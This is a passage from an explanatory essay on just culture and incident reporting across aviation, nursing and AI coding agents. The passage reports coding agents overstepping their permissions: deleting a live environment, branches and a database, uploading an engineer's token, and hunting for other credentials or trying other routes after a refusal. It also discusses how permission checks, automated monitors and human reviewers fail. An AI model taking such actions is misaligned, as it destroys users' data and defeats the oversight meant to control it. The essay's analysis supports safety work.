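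*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from GAIN, an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, gives the most dramatic figure for the law's effect, with Danish air traffic control receiving 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But Hudson quotes Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, then Naviair's head of incident investigation, as saying that controllers had previously reported only "separation losses", in which aircraft come too close together. The 980 reports covered every kind of event. The table separates these counts and adds figures from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented at an international conference.

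| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation losses, from controllers | About 15 a year | 40–50 a year | Nørbjerg, quoted by Hudson |
| All air traffic control reports | Separation losses only | 980 in the first year | Nørbjerg, quoted by Hudson |
| Flight reports, mainly from pilots | Number not given | More than 75% higher | Denmark |
| All reports to the regulator | Number not given | 3,617 in 2002 | Denmark |

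On a like-for-like comparison, reports of separation losses roughly tripled, and it seems unlikely that Danish controllers had become three times as careless. The overall increase also lasted. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

It is less clear how much of the increase came from removing the fear of punishment. The law also made reporting compulsory, created new categories and promised confidentiality. Naviair briefed its controllers, introduced electronic reporting and told people what it had learned from their reports. Any of these could have raised the number of reports.

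Some of the increase may also have been a recovery. A reporting law will look more successful if it follows a scandal that made people afraid to report. Suppose flight reports fell by half after the disclosures, from 100 to 50, and were still at that level when the law changed. A 75% increase would then bring them back to only about 88. This is an illustration, because Denmark's paper does not give the starting year for its comparison and the halving may not have applied equally to every type of report.

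Christensen also describes a case in which incident reports led to a safety campaign. The reports showed many runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Most involved leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator started the campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, so the campaign would have seemed to make things worse after one year, but they then fell steadily to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have first taught pilots to recognise and report incursions, then helped pilots avoid them.

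### Prosecuting air traffic controllers

The Dutch case is closer to Joan's, because the authorities accused particular people after an incident. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors nonetheless took three controllers to court. In 2002 the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them.

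Controllers' reports then fell by 50%, according to Julian Moxon in Flight International. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, which was campaigning for legal protection for controllers. The article does not give the number of reports or the dates compared. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control provider, says only that reports "tumbled" after the convictions, and calls this one of the few reported cases of its kind.

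Ordinary changes in traffic would not explain a fall of half, and the head of LVNL told Moxon at the time that the organisation was still suffering from it. The fall was probably real, but the exact figure is unreliable. The controllers received no penalty, so years of legal proceedings and a public finding of fault were apparently enough to frighten their colleagues.

LVNL says it now has an excellent reporting culture. Under rules dating from 2007, prosecutors do not pursue people for honest mistakes that came to light only because they reported them, and LVNL has seen no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years. It does not publish a count that would show how far reporting has recovered.

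There appear to be no counts for Switzerland. In *Just Culture in Switzerland*, Hummel and Baumgartner (2023) describe three prosecutions, including Fabian Hummel's own. He was controlling traffic at Zurich airport in March 2011 when two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways. One of the pilots noticed and stopped. Prosecutors brought charges in 2014, using the accident investigators' published report. A district court acquitted Hummel in 2016, a higher court convicted him in 2018, and the Federal Court overturned the conviction in 2019. He did not return to the tower until 2021. In another case, the Federal Court upheld a controller's conviction over two aircraft that came too close in 2013.

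In 2019, Job Brüggen argued in *Just Culture* that it was legitimate to assume that Swiss controllers were already reporting less, or in less detail, than controllers elsewhere. He was LVNL's safety officer and was familiar with the Dutch experience, but he had no Swiss figures to support this opinion.

Zurich airport and its air traffic provider made 21 changes after Hummel's incident, such as improving the system that warns of runway conflicts. So prosecution does not always prevent an organisation from learning. But everybody already knew about this incident, and official investigators examined it. If the prosecution harmed learning, it probably did so by discouraging controllers from reporting smaller incidents that nobody else had noticed.

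Eurocontrol's 2008 guidance, however, refers to evidence that prosecutions after accidents do not make people less willing to report incidents, even in the same organisation, though its summary does not identify that evidence. This may be compatible with the Dutch experience. Controllers may regard a prosecution after a fatal crash as exceptional, but the Schiphol incident harmed nobody and was the kind of event they had a duty to report, so a controller with a similar incident to report could easily imagine being prosecuted too.

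### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 Vaught was working as a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient with a brain bleed, needed a sedative called Versed for a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated cabinet that dispenses drugs.

*What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes what happened next, based on court documents. The cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam, so the search did not find it. Vaught then used an override, which gave her access to more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She was talking to a trainee and did not check the label before giving Murphey the drug, according to the UNT Health Science Center. Within an hour Murphey had no pulse, and she died within 12 hours.

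Vaught reported the error promptly, as her hospital, Vanderbilt, required. Vanderbilt dismissed her and reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing it publicly. Fortune (2022) reports that the hospital did not tell state or federal officials about the drug error, although the law required it to. Its chief executive later admitted that its response had been "too limited".

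On 25 March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In May the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to AACN (2022), an association of critical-care nurses.

The nurse reported her error, but Vanderbilt kept it from the regulators. An organisation can fear blame too, and a law that protects individual reporters would not have changed the hospital's reasons for not reporting it.

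Other hospitals did eventually learn from the case. *A failure in the medication delivery system* describes how Henry Ford Health, a Michigan hospital group, used it to improve its own handling of drugs. Its information came from news coverage, Vanderbilt's later plan to correct its problems, and a Tennessee Bureau of Investigation report. The criminal investigation made public some of what the hospital had kept private. That is a reason to investigate, though an independent safety investigator could have published the same facts without anyone facing prison.

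One lesson was that Versed and vecuronium share only their first two letters, so a cabinet that requires five letters would not have shown one to a nurse searching for the other. Becker's reports that one manufacturer had offered this feature since 2020, though hospitals had to opt in, and that another made it standard in 2022.

### What nurses said and what hospitals counted

After the RaDonda Vaught verdict, many people predicted that nurses would report less. Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing, told The Hospitalist that everybody agreed the verdict would have "a dampening effect" on reports of errors and near misses (*Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict*).

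For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight experienced nurses at one American teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All of them thought the publicity about Vaught's case might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. They were most troubled that Vaught had followed the reporting rules and her hospital had not supported her. Some said their own managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

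The case had also changed how the nurses worked, or how they expected to work. One said, "I would definitely be more cautious about overriding anything." Some would no longer accept a doctor's spoken order and waited for it to appear in the patient's record, even if this delayed care. Such caution could prevent a mistake like Vaught's, but nurses also said they needed overrides every day, and a delay can be dangerous in an emergency. To judge whether nurses were overriding more wisely, a researcher would need to know which overrides they had given up.

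The paper says that the interviews confirm fears about the verdict's effect, but they show only that these nurses shared those fears. Interviews with eight volunteers at one hospital, held within months of the verdict, cannot show how many reports went unfiled. People's accounts of their own defensiveness can also be wrong, as the American radiologists' may have been. A much bigger survey, described in Claims Journal (2016), has the same weakness. It asked 223,412 respondents at 967 American hospitals how likely people were to report various events, but did not count reports.

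A year after the conviction, Becker's asked four hospital systems what had changed. Two, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey and Cleveland Clinic, said staff were reporting more errors. Cleveland Clinic described a steady increase over nine months.

These statements count against the prediction that reporting would collapse, but they don't show that the verdict had no effect. Hackensack said staff had more time to report as COVID-19 cases declined. It had also connected its reporting system to patients' electronic records and begun recognising an employee each month for reporting a problem before it caused serious harm. Cleveland Clinic credited its safety programme and just culture policy. For example, if such changes alone would have raised reports by 30% and fear then reduced them by 10%, the total would still have risen by 17%.

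Neither hospital system gave figures, and leaders speaking to a trade magazine have a reason to emphasise good news. A safety executive at a third system, St. Joseph's Health, said that one event like Vaught's case can destroy trust that took years to build.

The verdict probably made many nurses more afraid. It may also have reduced reporting in places that did nothing to counter that fear, though there is no good evidence of a general fall. The Dutch figure, though flawed, is better evidence that prosecution can reduce reporting, because it measures what controllers did. But the Dutch reports came from close colleagues of the accused controllers, and most American nurses have never worked at Vanderbilt, so the Dutch result may not apply to them.

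Fear of punishment sometimes increases reporting. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier research, found that some nurses who feared punishment reported more errors and documented their work more carefully to protect themselves.

### How to read a change in the number of reports

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many of them people notice and how many of those they report:

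reports = incidents × share noticed × share reported

Suppose Joan's company has 100 faulty changes a year. Before Monday's meeting, reviewers notice 40 of them and report three-quarters of those, or 30. After the meeting, they read more closely and notice 60, but they are more afraid and report only half, which is also 30. The number of reports would stay the same even though blame had improved their checking and made them less willing to report.

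New rules about what to report can also change the total. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 on the reporting, analysis and follow-up* (2021) found that the EU's central database received just over 200,000 aviation reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Reports grew much faster than air traffic, but the regulation had both widened the range of events that people had to report and strengthened protection for those who reported them. The Commission could not determine whether people were reporting all the relevant events. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they sent them.

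As with the British Airways reports, it helps to look at serious events separately. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol most concerned about lack of reporting culture in some member states* says that reports of runway incursions in Europe rose from 55 in 1999 to 543 in 2004, while the number that posed a real risk fell. David Learmount, a journalist, reported a further rise the following year, which Eurocontrol also attributed to better reporting. That is reasonable, because near-collisions have many witnesses and are hard to hide, so if the rise had come only from carelessness, serious incursions should have increased too.

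Fear should produce the opposite pattern. Reports of minor events should fall first, while reports of serious ones hold steady because other people are likely to reveal those events anyway. If reports of small oddities stop after Monday but reports of major failures continue as before, a manager at Joan's company should suspect that reviewers still see the oddities but no longer report them.

A better measure compares reports with a record that doesn't depend on anyone volunteering information. Joan's company can list every approved change that engineers later had to reverse, and check how many of them reviewers had reported. If reviewers reported 15 out of 20 in the month before the meeting and 8 out of 20 in the month after, the share reported has fallen from 75% to 40%, regardless of how many faults the agent produced. A hospital could compare reports with its drug cabinet log, and regulators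 that require companies to report AI incidents could compare those reports with customer complaints.

But records of reversed changes leave out near misses. If Joan catches a dangerous change and refuses it, the log shows an ordinary refusal, and only she knows that the agent's summary almost fooled her again.

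## What companies and regulators change after an AI incident

What Joan's company changes depends on what its managers think went wrong. If they think a reviewer was careless, they will probably add a second reviewer. If they think a nightly job should never have been able to delete four thousand bookings at once, they might cap the number it can delete. Both diagnoses can be true, but a cap would limit how many bookings are lost even if both reviewers missed the next fault.

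### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and also sells, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the company's recent AI-related outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

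Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption was brief and affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon saying that its AI tool Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

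The two accounts differ mainly in which cause they emphasise. Amazon did not deny that AI tools were involved, but called their involvement a coincidence. It rejected the newspaper's claim that a second outage had hit AWS, then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

"User error" is an odd name for a misconfigured role, because it blames a person for a problem with the company's own controls. In cloud computing, a role is a set of permissions that an organisation gives to a person or program. The employee who used this one may not have configured it, and Amazon hasn't said who did. According to Engadget, managers had also set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and were tracking adoption.

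Amazon has a commercial reason not to blame a product it sells, but it attributed a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025 to a bug in its own automation software.

After the December outage, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Amazon's statement could mean that a colleague must approve only the granting of access, which would add little work and directly address the misconfigured role, or every use of that access, which would add much more work.

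Amazon publicly attributed the outage to user error, but that does not show that anyone was punished. The company did not name the employee, and the news reports describe no sanction. Nobody appears to have published evidence of how the incident, or Amazon's explanation of it, affected how engineers later supervised Kiro.

### The disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious outages in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Its retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said that best practices and safeguards for new uses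 of generative AI were not yet fully established.

According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly responded to the incidents with an email saying that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff would need approval from more senior engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that there was no such requirement, and in a public statement it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It also said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

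Amazon does seem to have tightened its rules. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced temporary practices to "introduce controlled friction" into changes to about 335 of the most important retail systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says they were to last 90 days. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the new practices covered every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

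Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing note before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon may have been correcting a mistake, since it says AI played a part in only one incident, or it may have wanted to keep an awkward diagnosis out of the discussion. If AI-assisted changes were a factor, engineers who read only the second version had less chance to learn about it.

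In the only incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This commission error had at least four causes: someone had left an old page online, the tool treated it as current, the engineer trusted the tool, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account. But it also says that its systems allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have", so it did not attribute the incident to the engineer alone. Amazon says it fixed the issue and updated its guidance.

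As with Kiro, there is no published evidence that anyone was punished or that people checked AI more or less carefully afterwards. A week after the meeting, an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people were relying on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's impression cannot show whether the outages had made reviewing better or worse.

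### Similar failures with other diagnoses

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries. The agent deleted branches (separate lines of work on a shared codebase) after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to the model being "overeager", meaning it took initiative its user had not intended.

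In an example adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete the shared copies as well as the local ones. The request was vague, so Anthropic could have blamed the user. Because it faulted the model instead, it built a tool that blocks such actions. Anthropic had its own reasons to fault the model, since it can retrain the model and sell the tool, but doing so also led to a fix that does not depend on every user writing more careful instructions.

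According to Nolan, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live version, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified which systems were real and which were safe to delete. AWS support helped him recover the data. Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both make and carry out changes had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

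Grigorev's account admits fault, but it also identifies the setup mistake and the missing checks, which others can look for in their own systems. Unlike the operators Dekker and Laursen describe, who confessed partly to end their managers' questions, he was writing about his own project and had much less to fear from a full explanation.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often review prevented damage,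 because people rarely report deletions they stopped. They do suggest that saying "the user approved it" often doesn't explain why an incident happened.

### How carefully people check agents' requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

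Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have come from differences between people, since the fastest clickers would have reached 50 prompts sooner. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than Joan would be. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not what for.

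In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers of real code over a longer period. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Reviewers could approve a change, ask for corrections or only comment. The table compares the first and last tenths of their reviews.

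| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The agents' proposed changes did not become noticeably smaller over the period. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Among reviewers who had worked with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for most of those agents, which makes it less likely that one improving agent explains the trend.

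But all the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers think habit is the better explanation, partly because the people whose approvals rose most also reduced their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on, which weakens this evidence. The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 in the second. The researchers interpret this as time spent waiting in a queue, though they did not observe anyone reading code.

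Users can approve more of an AI agent's actions without watching it less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped approving routine steps and started monitoring the agent's overall direction instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't assume it reflects growing trust.

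None of these studies measured blame, but they suggest that the reviewers at Joan's company will approve more and pay less attention as they see more requests, whatever happened at Monday's meeting.

### When a second approval helps

Suppose Joan and a colleague each catch 60% of faulty changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of the faults (40% × 40%) will get past both of them, so together they catch 84%. But each may relax because the other is also looking. If each then catches 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly less than Joan would catch alone.

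Two reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated checker reviewed the same dangerous commands as the human testers and blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were apparently hard for both. Two people who read the same misleading summary from an agent would probably share even more mistakes.

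A second approval is most useful when the second person knows something the first does not. A senior engineer who knew that Amazon's wiki page was out of date could have stopped the change that relied on it, but one who asked the same AI tool would probably have received the same advice.

Even a good second reviewer is worth the expense only for some changes. In the earlier example, faults would do an average of $20 of damage per change. If Joan catches 60% of the faults, $8 of that remains. A colleague who catches 60% of the rest saves $4.80 but uses $40 of working time. Suppose instead that one in 100 changes to jobs that delete live data has a $100,000 fault. The average loss is $1,000 per change, or $400 after Joan's review, so the same $40 of the colleague's time saves $240. The company should require a second approval for changes to deletion jobs, but one is enough for changes to button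 colours.

If a company requires two approvals for everything and hires nobody, a reviewer who handled thirty requests a day must handle sixty. The most experienced staff may have the least time to spare. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. A rule that sends all junior engineers' AI-assisted work to senior colleagues would add to that burden.

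The rule that Amazon denies having made would also give the company another person to blame, because a senior engineer would answer for code that a junior colleague had asked an AI to write. The senior engineer might refuse anything unusual, or approve it assuming the junior engineer had read it. If managers conclude after the next incident that both reviewers failed, they may add a third, much as hospital committees add alerts that they then find hard to remove.

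To keep approvals meaningful, Yu and colleagues suggest that companies rotate reviewers, take a second look when someone approves a long run of changes, and show reviewers their own approval rates beside data on later defects. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation, as well as training people to recognise fatigue and deliberately slowing them down at important moments. Neither paper tests its proposals. Checks on long runs of approvals could easily backfire after an incident, because a reviewer who is afraid of an audit can break the run by refusing a harmless change. Defect data seems more promising, because reviewers can learn from it whether their approvals were right.

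It may also help to ask people to approve something they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste rather than a caught mistake, but people evidently read the plans closely enough to disagree with them.

### Fixes that do not rely on attention

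Amazon's diagnosis of the Kiro outage suggests one such fix. If the employee's role had lacked permission to delete the environment, Kiro could not have deleted it, even with little supervision from the engineers. Joan's company could similarly let the agent edit code without giving it access to live bookings, and make the deletion job stop if it tries to remove more than a hundred bookings in one night.

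Software has to enforce these limits, because an agent that cannot do something one way may try another. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and was unsure whether it still respected the boundary. In another example adapted from Anthropic's log, an agent that could not log in began searching for other credentials. Rejecting a command may therefore leave the agent pursuing the same goal, so a reject button may give the overseer less control than it appears to.

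Permissions can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which the agent works freely inside an isolated area, called a sandbox, and asks for approval only when an action would cross the boundary. A prompt then means something unusual is happening. According to Anthropic, the drawback is that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. People who find this tiresome may switch the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

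Making actions reversible reduces the damage from wrong approvals, including those that two careful reviewers would miss. Instead of deleting expired bookings, Joan's job could hide them for thirty days, so that staff could restore them on Friday morning. A patient with an appointment at eight that morning might still miss it.

It would also affect when Joan should refuse a change. In the earlier model, a wrong acceptance caused a harm of 90 and a wrong override a harm of 10, so she should refuse any change with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If restoring the bookings reduces the 90 to 10, that threshold rises to 50%. She can then reasonably approve more changes, and has less to fear if one is wrong.

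Companies can also replace some human approvals with automated ones. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate AI checks each action, and in August 2026 the company made this mode the default for many Claude Code users. In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode did far better than the testers. But it is not reliable enough to work alone. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Engineers may also still be blamed after a bad enough incident, because managers could ask why they had left auto mode on.

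All these fixes depend on people setting them up properly. Amazon already used roles to limit access, and somebody configured one wrongly. But an engineer can test a permission before anything goes wrong, and a correct permission applies the same limits to the sixtieth request of the day as to the first.

### Who has to report an AI incident

Regulators depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The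 provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, will now receive reports from the providers it supervises directly. These include companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model.

It is unclear how much Article 73 covers in practice today. The amendment did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 113 of the EU AI Act now delays the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product laws. Many providers may therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 until those dates. Article 14, on human oversight, is also delayed.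 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments.

The Act already places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it treats as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes.

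California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's narrow definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model or by the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

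| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| To whom | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | Without undue delay | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | None in Article 55 | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
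| In force since | August 2026, but see the delay above | August 2025 | January 2026 |

None of these duties, including those in Article 73 of the AI Act, protects an overseer who admits a mistake. The AI Act separately extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, but someone who admits approving a faulty output is usually not reporting a breach. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns. The law would protect an employee for warning about a dangerous model, but it would not stop the company from disciplining the same employee for approving the model's action. Denmark's aviation law, by contrast, protects most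 people who report their own mistakes.

This gap could weaken the reporting duties. Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If an overseer is too frightened to mention it, the company may not know there is anything to report. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice says the reporting duty is meant to detect risks early and ensure accountability. Those aims can conflict if employees take accountability to mean they will be blamed.

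A company's diagnosis may also affect whether it reports the incident. Article 73 applies when an AI system has "directly or indirectly" led to a serious incident, and the provider must report once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. This wording can cover an incident in which a person approved the AI's output, but a provider that has already decided on "user error, not AI error" might persuade itself that no such link exists.

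Joan's incident probably falls outside both laws. A coding agent that maintains a booking system is unlikely to count as high-risk in Europe, and missed appointments are far less serious than the catastrophes SB 53 covers. Data protection law might require a report about the lost records. Apart from that, her company can record that the review failed and do nothing more. Neither law would normally require a report of Wednesday's near miss, which harmed nobody and which only Joan knows about.

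## Just culture after an AI incident: how it works and whether it helps

The head of engineering blamed Joan in front of a full meeting, four days after the deletions and before anyone had investigated. Under a just culture policy, the company would first have found out what happened, then worked out what kind of mistake Joan had made, and disciplined her only if she had been grossly negligent or had meant to cause harm.

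### Sorting mistakes from misconduct

Hospitals that adopt just culture often sort conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, the categories used in *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer who clicks "approve" while reaching for "reject" has made a human error. She needs support, and the screen may need a better layout. Skimming code because the tests usually catch faults is at-risk behaviour if the reviewer underestimates the risk, and the usual response is coaching. Joan's skimming was at worst in this category. A reviewer who can see that a change will delete live bookings, but approves it so that she can go home, is reckless, and the company can discipline her.

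James Reason proposed a more detailed procedure, which appears as a flow chart in EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of ‘Just Culture’ Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006). An investigator works through the chart's questions in order and stops when an answer settles the matter.

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the action and the harm? | If so, sabotage or similar |
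| Had they taken an unauthorised substance? | If so, substance abuse, with less blame if they had a medical condition |
| Did they knowingly break a safety procedure? | If so, possibly reckless, unless the procedure was unavailable, unworkable, unclear or wrong |
| Would a comparable person have done the same? | If not, possibly negligent, unless inexperience or poor training or selection explains it |
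| Do they have a history of unsafe acts? | If so, blameless, but they may need training or counselling; if not, simply blameless |

In the substitution test, the investigator imagines somebody with similar training and experience in the same position, with the same information and under the same pressure. If that person would probably have done the same, EUROCONTROL considers the error very likely to be blameless. It recommends leaving the test until near the end of the investigation, when the causes are clear. For example, an investigator who ran the test before reading the agent's misleading summary would imagine the wrong situation.

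Joan would probably pass, given her workload, the agent's misleading summary and the lack of any warning. It is less clear whether she knowingly broke a procedure. If the company required reviewers to read every line, she knowingly broke that rule, but nobody could follow it at thirty requests a day. The investigator would then conclude that the system had induced the violation.

The substitution test compares an operator's behaviour with what is normal, which may not be careful. If all of Joan's colleagues approve changes without reading them, they will all pass. That is a reason not to single anyone out, but it is also a sign of danger. A second chart in EUROCONTROL's guidance addresses this by also asking about unsafe practices across the whole unit, so that an investigator can trace a widespread violation to the organisation.

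### Blameless and restorative reviews

Software companies often hold a "blameless" review after an outage. The engineers reconstruct what happened, explain what they saw and expected, and agree on repairs. They assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, so nobody has to classify anybody's conduct. If evidence of sabotage turns up, managers deal with it separately. In a blameless review of Joan's Thursday, the engineers might begin by discussing why a deletion had looked like a tidy-up.

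In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues call the usual kind of just culture "retributive" because managers still ask how bad an error was and what consequences should follow. In a restorative review, the people affected instead ask who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to provide it.

After Joan's incident, the patients need new appointments and an explanation, and the clinics need to know which bookings disappeared. Joan may need help too, since her employer humiliated her in front of her colleagues. The company has to provide most of this, but Joan can give an honest account of what she saw and perhaps apologise. Kaur and colleagues regard meeting these needs as a form of accountability, though one concerned with what each person should do next.

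### Effects on attitudes

Most American hospitals in one survey had adopted just culture, yet many hospital staff still expected punishment. Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, combined a survey of 270 hospitals with national data on staff attitudes and quality of care. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), 211 of the 270 had adopted the policy. But in the national data, just over half of staff felt that their mistakes counted against them, and only 45% described their hospital's response to error as non-punitive, a modest improvement since 2007. Managers' ratings were about 20% higher than their staff's, so they are a poor guide to whether a policy has removed fear.

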